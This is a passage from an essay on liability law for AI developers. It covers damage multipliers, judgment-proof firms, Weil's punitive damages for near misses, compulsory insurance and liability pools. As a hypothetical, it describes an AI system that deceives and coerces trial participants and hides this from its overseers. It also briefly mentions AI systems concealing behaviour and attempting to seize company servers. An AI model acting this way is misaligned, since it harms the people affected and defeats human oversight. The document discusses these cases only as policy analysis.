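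Protected disclosure would instead let a developer report its findings without creating evidence against itself. If courts refused to admit test records in the example above, the strictly liable developer's cost of testing would fall from $7 million to $5.8 million, and it would test. But victims would lose the evidence and go uncompensated for 40 percent of the remaining harm. Barring the records only from claims for punitive damages would hurt victims less, but it wouldn't change this developer's choice, which depends on whether the records can be used to prove causation. Protection is easier to defend for findings that a developer reports promptly and acts on than for those it neither reports nor acts on.

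Outside evaluators address the problem more directly, because the developer no longer decides alone what to look for. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or credibly neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their models' risks properly. These evaluators would need a legal right to examine a model before release and to choose tests that the developer had not thought of or would rather not run. If they depended on the company's permission, a company worried about the results could refuse access or limit what they examined.

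## Harms that rarely lead to payment

A developer that finds a flaw has a financial reason to fix it only if the developer expects to pay when the flaw hurts someone. Economists call the chance that a harm ends in payment, through a judgment or a settlement, p. The deployment example has mostly used p = 1, but p is probably much lower for many AI harms.

### Why victims don't collect

Some losses are too small to sue over. If a chatbot's slightly wrong tax advice costs a million people $40 each, the total harm is $40 million, but hiring a lawyer would cost each person more than they lost.

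Other victims never learn that a model was involved. Sarel imagines a lawyer named Jack who asks ChatGPT how American and European law treat people who unknowingly buy stolen goods. ChatGPT answers that both protect the buyer, which is wrong about American law, and Jack copies this into a brief. His client may lose the case without finding out where the mistake came from. Even if the client finds out, he has no contract with OpenAI and would have to sue in tort for a financial loss, which negligence law seldom compensates. Jack has a contract, but OpenAI's terms in June 2023 disclaimed liability and required users to reimburse the company for third-party claims.

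Some harms also go uncompensated because no particular person suffers them. For example, a voter can't sue because the country has become less well informed. Sarel mentions the loss of trust in institutions that follows misinformation, and the US government's AI risk framework lists distorted elections and damage to the financial system.

Victims of an attack carried out with an open-weight model may know that AI was involved but be unable to show whose model it was, as in the earlier cyberattack example.

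Arbitration clauses, which appear in many consumer contracts, are another obstacle for customers. They send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court and often forbid customers to bring their claims together. The US Supreme Court upheld a ban on joint claims in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax. People who aren't customers never agreed to the clause, so it doesn't bind them.

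These obstacles compound. Suppose 80 percent of victims notice their loss, 60 percent of those can trace it to a particular model, 70 percent of those have a claim that the law recognises, and 75 percent of those sue and win. Only about 25 percent of victims collect, although most people get past each step. (These percentages are invented, and any figure for p in AI is for now largely a guess.)

### How low p can fall

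In the deployment example, care costs $10 million a block and cuts the expected harm from $50 million to $20 million. If p is the probability that a harm leads to payment, a careless developer expects to pay p × $50 million under either rule. Under strict liability, a careful developer expects to pay $10 million + p × $20 million, so it takes care only if p is more than one-third. Under negligence, a careful developer pays only the $10 million, so it takes care if p is more than one-fifth.

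At a p of one-quarter, the two rules therefore lead to opposite choices:

| Rule, when p is 25% | Pays without care ($m per block) | Pays with care ($m per block) | Takes care? | Blocks deployed | Net gain to society ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 12.5 | 15 | No | 6 | −45 |
| Negligence, full damages | 12.5 | 10 | Yes | 6 | 75 |
| Negligence, damages for added harm only | 7.5 | 10 | No | 6 | −45 |

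Strict liability did better than negligence when every victim collected, but here it does far worse. Under negligence, liability jumps when care falls below the due-care line, and this jump makes up for the low chance of paying. If courts awarded only the harm that carelessness added, as Grady and Kahan proposed, the jump would disappear. The chance of paying, p, would then have to reach one-third for negligence to induce due care, the same as under strict liability, and the developer would be careless under both rules.

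The comparison also assumes that p is the same under both rules, which is doubtful because only a negligence plaintiff has to prove carelessness. Since the threshold is one-fifth under negligence and one-third under strict liability, negligence keeps its advantage only if at least three in five of the victims who could collect under strict liability could also prove fault. Suppose 40 percent of victims can collect under strict liability but only 16 percent under negligence. A strictly liable developer takes care, because it expects to pay $18 million in total with care and $20 million without. Under negligence it doesn't, because it expects to pay only $8 million in damages for being careless, which is less than the $10 million cost of care.

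For small losses, the share who can prove fault may be well below three in five, because expert evidence on how a laboratory tested its model costs about the same for a $4,000 claim as for a $4 million one. Negligence has an advantage in the model at low values of p, but that advantage is fragile. It is most plausible for large individual injuries, where a lawyer will pay for the investigation and the main obstacle is tracing the harm to a model.

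### Multiplying damages by 1/p

The standard economic remedy is to raise the award. If a developer that causes harm h has to pay with probability p, and courts multiply damages by m, it expects to pay p × m × h, which equals h when m is 1/p. So if one victim in four collects, each victim who collects should get four times the loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) used this reasoning in *Punitive Damages* to argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

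With a multiplier of four, the strictly liable developer expects to pay a quarter of $200 million, or $50 million, for each careless block. For a careful block it expects to pay a quarter of $80 million, or $20 million, plus $10 million for care. These are the same costs it would face if every victim collected, so it takes care and deploys four blocks, and the net gain returns to $95 million.

The multiplier doesn't have to be exact. Any multiplier between three and five leads the developer to deploy four blocks, so a court could estimate p anywhere between 20 and 33 percent and still get the right result.

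Negligence needs a smaller multiplier than strict liability, since the award only has to make carelessness more expensive than care. If p were 10 percent, doubling the damages would leave the developer indifferent between the two, and any larger multiplier would make it take care. But no multiplier would stop it from deploying six blocks, because a careful developer owes no damages.

### When care changes the chance of paying

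Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, points out that the simple rule of multiplying damages by 1/p assumes that p, the firm's chance of having to pay, stays the same however the firm behaves. He gives the example of a firm with a 1 percent risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could change its operations so that a leak would do only $5 million of damage, which would reduce the expected harm by $10,000. If the firm has a 25 percent chance of paying either way, the change saves it only $2,500, and multiplying damages by four restores the full $10,000 saving.

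But suppose the alteration also makes the firm look more responsible, so that its chance of paying falls to 10 percent. Its expected liability then drops from $15,000 to $5,000. That $10,000 drop equals the harm prevented, so the firm has the right incentive without a multiplier. Applying a multiplier of four to every firm would cut this firm's expected liability by $40,000 for preventing $10,000 of harm. If its chance of paying fell to 5 percent, the best uniform multiplier would be 0.8, which is less than full compensation.

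Whether this objection matters for AI depends on why p, the victim's chance of collecting, is low. If victims don't notice the harm or can't trace it, a little more testing won't change p, and a multiplier of 1/p is about right. If juries doubt that the developer was at fault, more care lowers p further, and a multiplier can easily overdeter. In the earlier example where courts responded to care, the developer spent too much on precautions even without a multiplier.

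Some precautions, such as keeping a model's weights private, raise p. In the earlier example of weight release, victims could trace 90 percent of the harm after a closed release but only 30 percent after an open one, so a strictly liable developer published the weights. Doubling or tripling every award wouldn't change its decision, because its liability under both options would rise in proportion. A uniform multiplier also makes hiding evidence more profitable, since each claim the developer avoids would have cost it several times as much.

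Craswell shows that basing each defendant's multiplier on that defendant's own chance of paying solves both problems. The court would multiply damages by about 1.1 for closed release and 3.3 for open release. The developer would then expect to pay for all the harm, $20 million after a closed release or $40 million after an open one, so it would keep the weights private. In the toxic leak case, however, the firm that took the precaution would face a multiplier of ten and pay $50 million for a leak, while the firm that didn't would pay $24 million. Few people would consider that just, and Craswell finds that few legal systems, if any, work this way. American antitrust law, for example, triples damages for every defendant.

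### Who estimates p

A jury sees only the victim who got to court. To calculate p, the chance that a harm leads to payment, it would also need to know how many others were hurt and didn't sue, and it has no obvious way to find out. The developer may have some of the evidence in its logs, but it has a strong incentive to say that p is high. Craswell adds that a firm's behaviour depends on its own estimate of its chance of paying, which could differ from the true figure.

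Wealth is easier to measure, and plaintiffs' lawyers often point to it. In a brief filed with the Cato Institute, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) argue that a profit-seeking company's wealth is irrelevant to deterrence. A company will spend $100 on a safety device to avoid paying $200 in damages, whether its profits are in the thousands or the billions. Excessive awards can also lead companies to take wasteful precautions, raise prices and stop selling useful products. The argument applies well to developers with very high valuations, because a jury can't infer from a developer's size how many victims went unpaid.

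That brief supported Philip Morris, which an Oregon jury had ordered to pay a smoker's widow $821,485 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The multiplier principle would justify that ratio only if about one such victim in a hundred collected. For some AI harms, the share of victims who collect may be even lower.

### Limits on punitive awards

American courts generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, so a strictly liable developer that took all reasonable care wouldn't face them, whatever the value of p. Calandrillo (2010), in *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, would drop this requirement and award them whenever wrongdoers might escape liability, even if their conduct wasn't egregious. Without such a change, ordinary tort law can't produce the four-block result.

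The Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. In *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), which arose from the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, it cut a $2.5 billion punitive award to $500 million. *Variability in Punitive Damages* (Eisenberg, Heise and Wells, 2010) reports that the Court added that the constitutional limit "may well be 1:1". The decision's own limit applies only to maritime cases, and the Court derived it from the median ratio in past verdicts. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* (Hersch and Viscusi) concludes that this limit has no sound scientific basis. A median of past awards also does not reflect how many victims of a particular defendant went unpaid.

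A 1:1 ratio means that the victim gets twice the loss, and 9:1 means ten times. If legislators allowed multiplied damages under strict liability but courts applied these ceilings, the developer in the example would behave as follows:

| Chance of payment | Multiplier needed | Ratio of punitive to compensatory damages | Care with a 1:1 ceiling? | Care with a 9:1 ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1:1 | Yes | Yes |
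| 25% | 4 | 3:1 | Yes | Yes |
| 10% | 10 | 9:1 | No | Yes |
| 1% | 100 | 99:1 | No | No |

When 25 percent of harms lead to payment, even the strict ceiling causes little loss. The developer takes care and deploys five blocks instead of four, for a net gain of $90 million. When only 1 percent do, neither ceiling allows an award large enough to induce care. Negligence also fails to induce care, because a careless developer facing tenfold damages would expect to pay only $5 million a block.

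Multipliers raise a further difficulty because they make the developer pay for harm to people who never sued. In the 2007 Philip Morris case, the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, says the Court has "all but rejected" economic deterrence in favour of retribution, though she notes that states can still adopt deterrence as a goal of their own law. A state that did so would have a better argument for multiplied awards, but the federal ceilings would still apply.

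### If detection improves

Better tracing, through logging rules or forensic tools, would raise p and make a fixed multiplier too large. Suppose a statute sets the multiplier at four and p rises from 25 to 50 percent. Each careful block then costs a strictly liable developer $50 million, so it deploys only two, and the net gain falls from $95 million to $75 million. Under negligence, the multiplier would do no harm as long as courts measured care accurately, because a careful developer would still owe nothing. Legislators who expect detection to improve therefore have a reason to attach a fixed multiplier to negligence or review the figure regularly.

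### Class actions, regulators and fines

A class action raises p directly. One lawsuit on behalf of the million people with the bad tax advice is worth $40 million, enough to pay for experts. Because each person recovers only the actual loss, the limits on punitive damages don't apply. But class actions work best when everyone suffered the same wrong in the same way, and a chatbot gives each user a different answer. An arbitration clause may also rule out a class action, and class actions don't help people who can't identify the model.

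The arbitration clause doesn't bind a government agency, because the agency isn't a party to the customer's contract. An agency can also penalise a developer for harm that gives nobody a claim, or for carelessness that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, treat both the probability of detection and the size of the fine as choices for the state. Larger fines can partly substitute for more inspectors, and vice versa. If an agency discovered one careless block in ten, it would need a fine of more than $100 million a block to make care worthwhile. A fine for carelessness alone would leave the developer deploying six blocks, as it does under negligence, whereas a fine based on all the harm the developer caused would also limit deployment.

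Agencies can also lower fines for developers that report harm themselves. A developer that expects a one-in-four chance of an $80 million fine will report the harm if that cuts the fine to a little under $20 million. Its incentive to prevent the harm stays almost the same, and the agency saves the cost of an investigation.

Fines have another advantage over multiplied damages when the victim is a customer who could have prevented the accident. A business with good records of what its agent did might be almost certain to collect, and if damages were four times its losses, it would profit when the agent failed. A fine goes to the state, so it doesn't tempt the customer to let accidents happen, but it doesn't compensate the victim either. Ordinary damages for victims who can prove their claims, combined with a fine for the harm that goes unclaimed, would avoid both problems.

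The agency still has to find out about the harm, and it may be no better at this than the victims when the model is untraceable. Rules on logging or on the release of weights are probably more useful in those cases than any penalty. Victims of a catastrophe would certainly notice the harm, but the developer might be unable to pay for it. Weil's proposal for punitive damages over catastrophes that haven't happened addresses this problem.

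## Losses larger than the developer can pay

A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would leave many victims able and willing to sue, but the developer might not have the money to pay them. A defendant is judgment-proof when the damages it owes exceed its assets and insurance. Multiplying damages is the usual remedy when few victims collect, but it doesn't help here because a judgment-proof developer already can't pay the original damages in full.

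### How limited assets weaken each rule

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, considers an injurer with $30,000 who might cause a loss of $100,000. The injurer treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000, and so has too little reason to be careful or to avoid dangerous activities. An electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than $100 million.

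Under strict liability, an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and care rises gradually with wealth. Under negligence, care follows the same path at first but jumps to due care while the injurer is still too poor to pay for the whole loss. It jumps because an injurer who takes due care isn't liable, which is also why negligence did better when few victims collected. Negligence therefore induces due care over a middle range of wealth where strict liability doesn't.

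### A $200 billion catastrophe and a $5 billion developer

Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue against strict liability for the largest AI risks. He imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, a model that could cause $200 billion of harm, and a choice of three safety regimes.

| Safety regime | Cost ($m) | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society ($m) | Developer's cost under strict liability ($m) |
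|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but a strictly liable developer chooses the basic one because a catastrophe would cost it only the $5 billion it has. A 1 percent chance of losing that is an expected loss of $50 million.

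Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, depending on how well courts' judgments track the reductions in risk. The arithmetic supports this claim only for the advanced regime. If courts require that regime, the developer adopts it, because its $50 million cost is less than the $60 million the developer would expect to pay with the basic regime. If courts require the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid that $60 million cost, so it accepts being negligent and chooses the basic regime, as it would under strict liability.

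This is a problem for negligence because the Hand formula requires the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced regime and prevents $800 million more in expected harm. A court that applied the formula correctly would get less safety from this developer than a court that set the standard too low.

Even the advanced regime depends on juries clearing developers that adopt it. If developers that take only basic precautions are always held liable, a developer will choose the advanced regime only if its chance of still being held negligent is below 40 percent. Jurors who have just lived through a disaster may find negligence more often than that.

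Negligence also gives the developer some reason to care how large a disaster would be. Ramakrishnan compares two ways of releasing a model, one with a 1 percent risk of a $1 trillion loss and the other with a 1 percent risk of a $5 trillion loss. Either loss would bankrupt a strictly liable developer with less than $1 trillion, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the less dangerous release might persuade a jury that the developer was careful. He adds that a company's lawyers could use this argument internally to defend spending on safety, which they could not do under strict liability.

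*On the Judgment Proof Problem* raises a technical objection to Shavell's ranking. If care costs money rather than effort, strict liability can induce more care than negligence. When a firm goes bankrupt, the money it spent on safety would have gone to the victims anyway, so strict liability in effect gives it a discount on precautions. The discount is tiny when catastrophes are improbable. For the advanced regime it is 0.5 percent of $50 million, or $250,000, which doesn't change the developer's choice.

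### Richer developers

The advantage of negligence depends on how much the developer has to lose.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, advanced regime required | Negligence, comprehensive regime required |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Basic | Advanced | Basic |
| $20 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced |
| $35 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Comprehensive |
| $50 billion | Comprehensive | Advanced | Comprehensive |

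If courts require the comprehensive regime, developers adopt it once their assets exceed $30 billion. Under strict liability they adopt it only above $37.5 billion, because they would still have to pay for a catastrophe that happened despite the precautions. Compared with requiring the comprehensive regime, requiring only the advanced one improves precautions among developers worth between $4 billion and $8 billion but weakens them among those worth more than $30 billion, which would otherwise have adopted the comprehensive regime.

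The largest developers are well above these thresholds. Ramakrishnan's list of leading firms includes Google DeepMind and Meta, and he cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that big American technology companies were spending more than $700 billion on AI that year. Firms of that size would adopt the comprehensive regime under strict liability, so his example is a weaker argument against strict liability than it first appears. It applies better to smaller developers and to firms whose value is mostly expected future profits, which a disaster could wipe out before any victim collected damages.

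A catastrophe could cost far more than $200 billion. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a model carried a 0.1 percent risk of a loss that size, a precaution that halved the risk would be worth $8 billion to society. A strictly liable developer with only $500 billion to lose would pay at most $250 million for it. A negligence rule could induce the developer to spend more, but never more than it expected to save by escaping liability.

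Neither rule does much to discourage release. With the basic regime, the $5 billion developer will release the model if it expects to earn more than $60 million from it, although release costs society about $2 billion. If negligence law requires the advanced regime, the developer will release the model if it expects to earn more than $50 million, although release still costs society about $1 billion.

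### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil agrees that ordinary damages can't deter an uninsurable catastrophe, his term for one so large that no court could enforce the award. He proposes charging the developer for that risk earlier, in cases where a smaller accident suggests that something much worse could have happened. He combines this with strict liability and compulsory insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

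His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. The drug injures 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each. The jury finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million on top of the $100,000.

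Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

N is the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. EP measures how much precautions against this plaintiff's injury would reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halved the injury also halved the catastrophic risk, EP would be 1, and if they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, it would be 0.2. EA is the average of this figure over all the compensable harms. Plaintiffs therefore receive more under the formula if their injuries came from the same flaw that could have caused the catastrophe.

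CT is the expected harm, so the clinical trial example works only if the $10 million of injuries was certain to happen. If the injuries had a 10 percent chance of happening, CT would be $1 million, and the court would have to award the participants a total of $20 billion in punitive damages for the developer to expect to pay $2 billion. Weil writes that estimating CT in practice means working out how much harm the system has actually done. A court that did this would award only $2 billion, so the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

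The proposal can work even when the developer can't pay the full award. Suppose near misses are ten times as likely as catastrophes in Ramakrishnan's example, and each safety regime reduces both by the same proportion. The right punitive award would then be $20 billion, which would bankrupt the $5 billion developer.

| Safety regime | Chance of near miss | Developer's cost, strict liability alone ($m) | Developer's cost with punitive damages for near misses ($m) |
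|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 60 | 560 |
| Advanced | 5% | 75 | 325 |
| Comprehensive | 1% | 205 | 255 |

The developer now chooses the comprehensive regime because it has many more ways to lose everything. This happens only if near misses are at least six and a half times as likely as catastrophes, and nobody knows the true ratio for frontier models.

### Objections to Weil's proposal

The most serious objection is that a developer could prevent the warning incidents without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose a $20 million filter added to the basic regime stops most small deceptions, cutting near misses from 10 percent to 1 percent, but leaves the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent. The developer would expect to pay $130 million in all, about half the cost of the comprehensive regime, so it would buy the filter and society would lose most of its warnings.

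Weil replies that the formula already deals with this. If near misses become rarer, CT falls and each award rises, so the developer's expected punitive bill stays the same unless it eliminates compensable harm altogether. But this holds only while the developer can pay the award. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and its expected harm from catastrophe is $2 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 10 percent, the award is $20 billion, and at 5 percent it is $40 billion. Below 4 percent, the award exceeds the developer's assets. At 1 percent, the award should be $200 billion, but the developer can pay only $50 billion, so its expected payment is $500 million instead of $2 billion. The reply therefore fails for the developers that are best at suppressing near misses. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says this failure mode worries him.

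Some catastrophes may also come without warning, because an AI system capable enough to conceal its behaviour might cause no small accidents before a large one. Weil answers that his proposal can work without any near misses, as long as developers expect that a dangerous model would probably cause one. He thinks a near miss could come from a failed attempt to take control of a company's servers, or from a system with goals too narrow to make it hide. He accepts that if developers can be confident no near miss will happen, they will take too much risk and other policies will be needed.

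A jury would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts disagree enormously about such risks. Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury makes it later than a regulator would, after seeing how the system failed. Jurors would judge what a reasonable developer should have estimated when it released the model, so the accident wouldn't raise the estimate. He also argues that juries only need to be right on average. But if they consistently estimated the catastrophic risk at a tenth of its true size, the developer in the table would choose the advanced regime instead of the comprehensive one.

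The legal barriers are higher than the practical ones. The limits on ordinary punitive awards apply here too, and the $20 million award in the clinical trial is 200 times the participant's loss. Weil argues that state courts could stop requiring malice or recklessness, though he prefers legislation because developers would know the rule in advance. Neither courts nor legislatures in the states can remove the constitutional limit. The 2007 Philip Morris decision on people outside the lawsuit is also hard to reconcile with damages for people who were never injured.

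Few people would think the victim of a $100,000 injury should receive $20 million. Weil suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that part of the punitive award go to an AI safety fund. This would leave the developer's incentive unchanged, provided victims still received enough to make suing worthwhile.

### Compulsory insurance

Developers won't buy enough insurance voluntarily. Shavell shows that an injurer with $30,000 in assets who bought $100,000 of coverage would spend 70% of the premium on losses it wouldn't otherwise have to pay. Some injurers who dislike risk will insure if they are rich enough, but one that considers only expected costs won't. If courts apply negligence accurately, nobody buys insurance, since taking due care is cheaper.

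Requiring insurance puts more money at stake. Suppose the law made the $5 billion developer carry $10 billion of cover, roughly the largest policy now available according to the AXRP interview. If the insurer could see which safety regime the developer used and charged accordingly, the developer would pay $160 million in total with the basic regime, $125 million with the advanced one and $215 million with the comprehensive one, so it would choose the advanced regime. The comprehensive regime would become worthwhile only with $32.5 billion of cover.

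If the insurer can't see how careful the developer is, the premium doesn't depend on the developer's precautions. The developer then considers only its own $5 billion, as under the basic regime. Full cover would be worse, because the developer would have nothing at stake and would take no precautions. Shavell gives the example of a utility with $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. The utility might then neglect staff training that it would have paid for if its own money had been at risk. An AI insurer could confirm that a developer has isolated its test environment, but would find it much harder to tell whether the developer had searched seriously for dangerous abilities.

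Weil also favors requiring insurance because some executives think the risk of catastrophe is negligible, so the threat of paying for one doesn't change what they do. An insurer has to make its own estimate of the risk, and a developer could deploy its model only if it persuaded an insurer to sell it a policy or raised enough capital to insure itself. The argument works only if insurers are more cautious than developers about a risk with no loss history.

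*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurance makes firms safer. Trout works for an AI insurer, so he has an interest in the answer, but he doesn't claim that it always does. Insurers have enforced safety codes, audited customers and paid for safety research. They have also underpriced risks to win market share and encouraged customers to comply only on paper or hide information. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring outweighs the carelessness that cover encourages.

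For frontier AI, Trout expects the gain to be largest for catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers, since market pressure already gives developers some reason to avoid harming their own users. He opposes a broad insurance mandate covering many ordinary risks. He would prefer one that led to a single specialised insurer covering a few major developers for the catastrophes that policies typically exclude. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. He would not let a developer satisfy the mandate through a pure captive, an insurer it owns itself, which would bring in neither outside money nor an independent opinion. A monopoly insurer would have no competitor to undercut, and its members would have a reason to check on one another, but they would also share an interest in a low estimate of the risk.

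Weil's and Trout's mandates require the insurer to know different things. Weil would tie the amount of cover to a model's capabilities, which tests can partly measure. The premium can improve safety only if the insurer also measures the developer's precautions, which remains difficult under both proposals.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could dramatically raise what the people it is meant to protect pay to insure against injury, leaving them worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded that increase. His argument is about AI harms in general, but it probably matters most for ordinary injuries, where people can already get health or property insurance more cheaply.

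### The nuclear model

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for insuring a technology that could cause a disaster. The Price-Anderson Act caps operators' liability and in practice makes them liable for a serious accident without proof of fault. It also requires them to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if the damage exceeds that coverage.

Pooling weakens a developer's own incentive to take care but gives the other members of the pool a reason to monitor it. Suppose five AI developers shared a $10 billion liability equally, with a cap at that amount. The developer responsible for an accident would pay only $2 billion, so on its own it would choose the basic regime. Moving to the advanced regime would cost it $40 million more and save it only $10 million in expected liability, but would save the other four $40 million in total. They would have a reason to insist on the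 advanced regime if they could see what the developer was doing. Even with perfect monitoring, the comprehensive regime would not be worthwhile to the group, because the cap removes the group's benefit from preventing the other $190 billion of harm.

A pool without a cap would do somewhat better. Oxford Law Blogs describes a proposal for shared residual liability, modeled on the state associations that pay the debts of failed insurers. Frontier developers would jointly pay for catastrophic damages that one of them couldn't cover alone. Five developers with $5 billion each would have $25 billion at stake, still below the $37.5 billion needed to make the comprehensive regime worthwhile. Adding one very rich developer would raise the total above that threshold in this example, but that developer would have good reason to object.

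Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because he thinks Price-Anderson, which caps liability, depends on regulators knowing how to make a plant safe. Regulators did know this, and nuclear power has been much safer than coal or gas, though he blames the same regulation for almost entirely stifling the industry. Nobody knows which rules would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. A cap would remove the developer's incentive to find out, and regulators would have nothing adequate to replace it. He accepts the model only for those who see liability mainly as a way to compensate victims. His objection applies to the cap but not to strict liability or pooled cover, which fit his own proposal.

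A government programme could charge developers for the risk before any harm occurred. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes compulsory government indemnity, for which each developer would pay a fee based on its estimated risk. The estimates would come from surveys of experts, including the developers' own, scored in a way designed to reward honest answers. A developer can often afford the expected cost of a catastrophe even when it couldn't pay the full cost. In Ramakrishnan's example, the fee would be $2 billion with the basic regime and $200 million with the comprehensive one, so the $5 billion developer would choose the comprehensive regime. The scheme doesn't need near misses, but experts would have to be able to tell a 1 percent risk from a 0.1 percent risk.

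Shavell considers several other remedies. Requiring a minimum level of assets would keep out firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. Shavell (2005) also warns of this in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Extending liability to a parent company or a controlling investor works if that party has money at stake and can influence the developer's decisions, which may be true of some cloud companies that work closely with AI developers. Criminal penalties can deter managers whose company has nothing left to lose. Direct safety regulation works regardless of a firm's wealth, but it doesn't make the firm pay for the harm that remains.

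### Harms that no liability rule reaches

If a catastrophe causes human extinction or otherwise destroys the legal system, and no near miss came before it, the developer never pays damages under either negligence or strict liability. Liability also doesn't cover some smaller harms. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of a developer that publishes details of how it trained a model. This helps slower rivals catch up, and the leading firms respond by taking less care. If one of the leading firms then causes an accident, no court would hold the first developer responsible, because the chain of causation is too long.

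Foreign developers may have few assets in the country where their models injure people, and strict rules in one country could encourage companies to move to another. Treaties requiring countries to enforce each other's court judgments would help, though Weil doubts that one between the United States and China is feasible. A developer may also be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model, however much it would owe if the theft led to a disaster. Weil thinks developers may need direct government help with security in such cases.

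Liability influences governments least, because the law shields many of them from lawsuits and officials respond more to politics than to damages that taxpayers would pay. If a state nationalised its leading AI laboratories, the prospect of damages would no longer do much to make them careful.

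## Benefits that developers do not capture

Liability can also discourage AI too much, because some of a model's benefits go to people who never pay for it. The deployment example left these benefits out by treating the developer's earnings as the model's whole value. If a bank uses a model to find a flaw in a piece of free software, everyone else who runs that software is safer. A strictly liable developer pays for the harm its model does to strangers but earns nothing from benefits like these, so it may deploy too little.

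### Hylton's theory

Keith Hylton, a law professor at Boston University, thinks the usual account of strict liability is incomplete because it recommends the rule when restraining injurers matters more than restraining victims, but doesn't explain when that is so. *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (Hylton 2008) offers two tests: whether people expose each other to similar risks, and whether an activity's benefits, as well as its risks, fall on outsiders.

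In *Tort Theory and the Restatement, in Retrospect*, Hylton (2024) applies these tests to decided cases. Blasting endangers the neighbours and gives them little in return, so courts make blasters strictly liable. Water pipes can burst too, but a town's standard of living depends on them, so courts apply negligence. The theory also explains why courts usually hold keepers of dangerous animals strictly liable but have been reluctant to do so for zoos, wildlife parks and dogs that guard against predators. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a New York court said that the victim of an industrial accident is compensated "by the general good, in which he shares".

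*The Domain of Torts* argues that the liability rules that apply to an injurer depend on whether it seeks a private or a public benefit. That test is hard to apply to a company that sells subscriptions and also gives away its model weights.

These theories try to explain court decisions, but the decisions can be read in other ways. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), water overflowed from a bathroom and ruined a dealer's books two floors below. Hylton says the court rejected strict liability because a water supply benefits society, while Shavell says it did so because ordinary plumbing isn't very dangerous. If a technology is both dangerous and widely useful, Hylton's reading could leave its developers liable only for negligence, while Shavell's would make them strictly liable.

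Hylton's first test is the weaker one. He argues that if everyone in a town used the same amount of dynamite, strict liability would be unnecessary. Shavell considers a similar argument about farmers whose fires sometimes spread to one another's land. Damages might cancel out over the years, but if each farmer had to pay for the harm he caused, he would still burn less and watch his fires better, and all of them could gain. In any case, frontier developers expose millions of people to risks that those people don't impose in return. The case for negligence therefore has to rest on the spillover benefits.

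### Spillovers in the deployment example

Each block in the example costs $10 million in care and still causes $20 million of harm to strangers. The developer deploys four blocks under strict liability and six under negligence. Suppose each block also brings strangers a spillover benefit of $12 million. The fifth block then produces $37 million of benefits at a cost of $30 million, so it is worth deploying, but a strictly liable developer leaves it out because the developer earns only $25 million from it. The sixth block produces $27 million of benefits at the same cost, so it isn't worth deploying, but a developer under negligence deploys it.

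| Spillover benefit ($m per block) | Best number of blocks | Loss under strict liability ($m) | Loss under negligence ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 20 | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Negligence works best when spillover benefits are about as large as the residual harm, because the developer then ignores a cost and a benefit that roughly cancel out. In this example, negligence does better than strict liability once the spillover exceeds $10 million, which is half the residual harm. That threshold can differ in other cases because, as Shavell notes, the better rule also depends on how many customers a change in price would affect.

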